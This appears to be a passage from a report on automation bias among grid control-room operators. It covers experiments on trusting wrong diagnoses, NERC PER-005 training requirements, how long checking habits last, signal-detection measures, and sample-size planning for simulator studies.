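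In one of the experiments, the aid gave 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of them had also seen it fail at the beginning. Two of these 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen an earlier failure. In the longer sessions, of about two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings when the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they kept checking just as much.

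The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 11 errors in all, and two hours is short compared with months of shifts. Still, the result suggests that operators should experience a few of the tool's failures in training before they face one on the grid.

The experiment also shows why the form should include a reading. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had opened them all, but 4 of these couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway.

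An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues had a similar result. Of 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of the 18 had opened every necessary reading. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who missed it did not.

An operator might likewise open the North display, expect to see zero and close it without noticing that it reads 150. This would count as a check in a record of opened displays. Typing the number may prevent the mistake because the operator has to read it first, but Manzey and colleagues asked about the readings only after the decision, so they didn't test whether typing helps.

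### Where the exercise fits in PER-005

North American companies could include the exercise in the training they already have to provide. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* standard (PER-005-2) covers operators at reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators. According to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), it also extended the previous standard to certain staff of transmission owners and generator operators, and to people who support real-time operations.

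For its control room operators, a company must do the following:

- It lists the real-time tasks that affect reliability, using a documented method, and reviews the list every calendar year.
- It bases its training on that list and evaluates the programme every calendar year.
- It verifies at least once that each operator can perform the tasks assigned to him. When it adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that operators can perform the new version.
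- It provides emergency training on a simulator or similar technology if it controls facilities that have interconnection reliability operating limits, or has protection systems or operating guides for dealing with violations of them. Breaking one of these limits could cause outages across a wide area.

None of the requirements mentions automated advice, and the standard sets no yearly number of training hours. A company could add "verify a high-consequence advisory against independent evidence" to its task list. It would then have six months to check that every operator can do this, and it could use the exercise to show that they can.

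The standard's guidance recommends measurable or observable criteria, such as how quickly or accurately someone must perform a task. For this task, an operator might have three minutes to name a suitable source, read it correctly and reach a decision that fits the reading.

Adding the task also makes the training records subject to audit. The company can use a supervisor's check sheet or an assessment result to show compliance, so it can keep the debrief separate from those records, like its other coaching notes.

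An operator who passes an assessment by checking an advisory while an instructor watches may still not check one on a quiet night shift. NERC's *PER-005-1 Reference Document* (2008), written for the previous version of the standard, already listed forecasting and study tools among the training topics. But training on the tools isn't enough either, because an operator can know how to use a tool without knowing how it fails.

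### Does checking become a habit?

One exercise might be enough if checking then became a habit for operators. Evidence on whether such habits last comes mainly from medicine, so applying it to operators is an inference.

In the antibiotic trial, written justifications lost most of their benefit within a year after the prompts ended. Even peer comparison became less effective. Its benefit relative to education alone shrank by 3.9 percentage points in that year (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.7), according to Healio.

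*Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* reports a similar partial loss in 29 primary care practices that received an educational session and feedback comparing them with their peers. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for respiratory illness before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped. About half of the improvement remained. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes may have contributed.

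The effect of monitoring can also fade while the monitoring continues. In a study described in UCLA Anderson Review, Staats, Dai, Hofmann and Milkman examined hospitals that electronically monitored whether caregivers cleaned their hands. Compliance improved for nearly two years, then declined, and after three years it was back to its first-month level. The researchers warn that managers can't "monitor and forget". In units that stopped monitoring individuals, compliance fell below its level before the programme, so the monitoring seems to have weakened the caregivers' own motivation.

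This suggests that if a company introduces an accountability scheme in its control room and abandons it a year later, it might end up with less checking than it had at the start. The hand-cleaning result may not carry over, because judging an advisory is more complex than cleaning one's hands. Even so, the company should decide whether it can sustain the reviews before it starts them.

The company can also test whether checking advisories has become a habit. In a later exercise, the instructor tells operators truthfully that nobody will ask them to explain their decisions in that session. If they verify as many advisories as before, checking has probably become a habit. If they verify fewer, they were checking partly because they expected questions. The test may overstate the habit, because the operators still have to explain their decisions in their normal work.

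No study shows how often operators should repeat the exercise. Every six months seems a reasonable start, and the company can lengthen the interval if results stay stable.

### Measuring reliance

Four measures cover the main ways in which operators can use advisories well or badly.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verification rate | Share of advisories for which the operator consulted suitable independent evidence before deciding | He may look without taking in the reading |
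| Wrong advisories accepted | Share of wrong advisories that the operator followed | Wrong advisories are rare outside a simulator |
| Right advisories rejected | Share of right advisories that the operator did not follow | On a real grid, it can be hard to establish which advisories were right |
| Time to act | Time from the appearance of the advisory to the decision | A quick decision may be expert or careless |

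Experts should decide before the exercise which evidence counts as suitable. Manzey and colleagues distinguished the readings students needed to check a diagnosis from those that were only useful. In their first experiment, students opened fewer of the useful readings over time but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Someone who only counted opened displays would have thought the students were getting careless, when they were mostly getting more efficient.

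The verification rate also depends on how difficult the checks are. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to confirm a diagnosis. If the second exercise has easier checks than the first, the verification rate could rise without any change in the operators. Instructors should therefore match the cases in the two exercises for difficulty.

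Time to act should be reported separately for urgent and ordinary cases, because correctly rejecting a recommendation is still a failure if the line has already tripped. The results should also include a separate count of how many of the unreported problems operators found, since none of the four measures includes omission errors.

Some researchers record people's decisions before and after they see the advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that helps people detect cyber intrusions on drones, measures how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Unlike an acceptance rate, these measures show whether the advice changed the decision. But they require operators to decide before they see the advisory, so they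 are suitable only for a few simulator cases.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

An operator can catch more wrong advisories just by rejecting more advisories of every kind. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell two kinds of things apart, distinguishes this from a better ability to tell wrong advisories from correct ones.

The theory assumes that every advisory gives the operator some degree of suspicion. Wrong advisories seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The operator rejects an advisory when his suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d'*, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and right advisories, measured in standard deviations:

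*d'* = *z*(share of wrong advisories rejected) − *z*(share of right advisories rejected)

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal distribution. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(75%) is 0.67, *z*(20%) is −0.84 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. A *d'* of zero means the operator rejects wrong and right advisories equally often. An operator who lowers the threshold for rejecting advisories rejects more of both kinds, but *d'* stays the same.

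Suppose that before the scheme, operators reject 50% of wrong advisories and 5% of right ones. The table compares this with two possible results of the scheme. The yearly figures assume that operators reject the high-consequence advisories in the invented control room at the same rates.

| | Wrong advisories rejected | Right advisories rejected | *d'* | Wrong ones accepted per year | Right ones rejected per year |
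|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 11 | 218 |
| More suspicion | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 5.5 | 872 |
| Better judgement | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 5.5 | 218 |

Operators catch 75% of the wrong advisories in both results, so a company that counted only caught errors would rate them equally. But in the second row *d'* has fallen slightly, which means the operators have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Only the third row shows the improvement that an accountability scheme is supposed to produce.

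Making operators more suspicious may still be worthwhile. In the second row, operators wrongly accept about 5.5 fewer advisories a year but needlessly reject about 650 more, or roughly 120 for each error caught. The company benefits if accepting a wrong advisory does more than 120 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This could be true if a wrong advisory might black out a city, but probably not if it only wastes fuel. The company therefore has to consider the harm from each kind of mistake as well as operators' sensitivity.

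The calculation assumes that suspicion varies by the same amount for wrong and right advisories, which may be false when a single reading shows whether the advisory is right. It also fails for an operator who catches every error, because *z*(100%) is infinite. An operator who catches 75% of errors in the long run will catch all five in an exercise about 24% of the time, so it is better to calculate *d'* for groups than for individuals. A difference as small as that between 1.64 and 1.52 could easily be due to chance.

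### Trust and workload in grid studies

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a tool, but this attitude can differ from how much they rely on the tool in practice, as Wenskovitch and colleagues' pilot shows. Its only participant resolved seven simulated grid problems with and without ACAT in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

The researchers combined several measures:

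- After each trial, a questionnaire asked about trust in ACAT or, in trials without it, in the written operating procedures.
- A workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, asked about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.
- A wearable sensor recorded how much the time between heartbeats varied. This variation tends to fall as mental workload rises.
- Software recorded how long he took, how much he changed on the simulated grid and whether any limits remained violated.

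In five of the seven scenarios, his trust in ACAT averaged between 1.73 and 2.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. But ACAT may have helped him in one of these five, where a transformer was lost at the start. He took longer with ACAT (918 seconds, compared with 468 without it), but he solved the problem with much smaller changes to the grid. He had already faced the scenario once without ACAT, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

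In the same scenario, the participant reported more mental demand and effort with ACAT, but his heartbeat data suggested slightly more workload without it. Using only one of these measures could therefore have led evaluators to either conclusion, depending on which they chose.

None of this shows whether he relied on ACAT correctly, because the researchers didn't set out to test him with advisories they knew to be right or wrong. His distrust was at least partly reasonable. ACAT often recommended cutting off some customers' supply, a last resort for operators, and he resolved every scenario without doing so. ACAT also identified places on the grid by number, while operators know them by substation name.

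*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), a control-room study not specific to grids, reports that participants who trusted the AI more reacted faster and had a lower pulse. Participants who rated the system more helpful accepted its suggestions more often. These correlations don't distinguish justified confidence from automation bias, since a complacent operator may also be quick and calm.

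Trust and workload are worth recording in the exercise, because a scheme that exhausts operators or destroys their confidence in a good tool won't last. But these measures can't replace seeded errors as a test of reliance.

### Why live data are slow

Suppose a company wants to know whether its scheme has raised the share of wrong high-consequence advisories that operators reject from 50% to 75%. It compares a period before the scheme with one after it. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size (80% power), and it accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of wrong advisories needed in each period is

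*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.50)² ≈ 55.

The invented control room receives about 22 wrong advisories a year, so each period would have to last two and a half years and the whole comparison would take five. By then the company may well have replaced its software and some of its operators, and it couldn't tell whether the scheme had caused the change. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, would take about 384 wrong advisories in each period, which means each period would last more than 17 years.

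These estimates are optimistic because they assume that engineers discover every wrong advisory. The company also could not speed up the comparison by planting wrong advisories in live operation, because an operator might act on one before anyone could intervene.

The verification rate gives a faster result. With 219 decisions a year in the 5% random sample, the company could collect 55 in about three months. It would have to calculate the rate from before the scheme using stored display records, since asking operators for log entries would already start the scheme. But the students Manzey and colleagues tested often checked and still missed the error, so a higher verification rate is only a first sign of success.

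### How many operators a simulator needs

A simulator exercise could give each of 11 operators five seeded errors, for 55 in total. But five decisions by one person provide less information than five decisions by five people, because a careful operator tends to be careful every time. The intraclass correlation measures this consistency as the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people.

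If the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the company has to multiply the required number of errors by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. Each group then needs about 99 seeded errors, which takes about 20 operators. The 0.2 is an assumption, and at 0.4 each group would need about 29 operators.

Showing each operator ten wrong advisories would reduce the number of operators needed per group only from 20 to 16, and it would make the tool look even less reliable than it is. The other 25 advisories in the exercise are correct, so the comparison could also reveal whether operators become too suspicious of the tool. With the same correlation, 20 operators per group are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 20% in the share of correct advisories they reject.

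The hypothetical control room has only about four operators, too few to run this comparison alone. Several companies could use the same cases and combine their results. Each company would assign its own operators at random, so that differences between companies don't distort the comparison.

Testing the same operators before and after the scheme would take fewer people, perhaps nine or ten if individual differences stay constant. But by the second test, they would already have practised once and seen the tool fail. Without a comparison group, the company might attribute an improvement to accountability when it came from what operators learned from the seeded errors.

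### Separating accountability from knowledge of the tool

When a scheme introduces several measures together, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing* describes a programme in rural China that gave doctors guidelines, training and monthly prescription review meetings, and gave parents educational material. After six months, the programme had reduced the antibiotic prescription rate for children with respiratory infections by 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16 to 42). Because clinics received the whole programme at once, the result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the review meetings.

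A control room that introduces training, forms and reviews together will have the same problem. Knowledge of errors is an especially likely alternative explanation, because the lesson about error types reduced commission errors in Skitka's crew experiment without any accountability to a reviewer. A comparison with four groups can separate the two:

| | No explanation expected | Explanation expected |
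|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the tool | 10 operators | 10 operators |
| Training plus a lesson on how the tool fails | 10 operators | 10 operators |

All 40 operators work through the same advisories and are told that some may be wrong. They all use the same form, because a field for a meter reading could improve checking by itself. The lesson covers typical faults, such as a false breaker status, and the readings that reveal them. Only the operators in the right-hand column are told that a respected colleague will ask them to explain their decisions. The person who scores the checks doesn't know which group an operator belongs to.

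To estimate the effect of accountability, the researchers compare the 20 operators who expect to explain their decisions with the 20 who don't. They estimate the lesson's effect by comparing the two rows. The lesson might also make accountability work better, because operators would know what to look for. Detecting this interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a separate effect of the same size, so a study of 40 operators could provide only weak evidence of it.

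The companies should run the comparison before they introduce the scheme, because operators who already explain their decisions every week won't believe that nobody will ask for an explanation. They should also test every operator before debriefing any of them, because those debriefed first may tell their colleagues where the errors are.

Operators in any group may also learn from each error they catch during the exercise, so the first seeded error is the cleanest test of accountability, and the researchers should report its results separately. Because it provides only one decision per person, a conclusive result from first errors alone would require about 55 operators in each of the two groups being compared.

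If operators who expect to explain their decisions have a higher *d'* than those who don't, accountability adds something beyond knowledge of the tool. If only the lesson raises *d'*, the company could teach the lesson and drop much of the written justification. A null result would not rule out a worthwhile effect, though. Even if the groups with and without accountability caught the same share of errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 18 percentage points in either direction.
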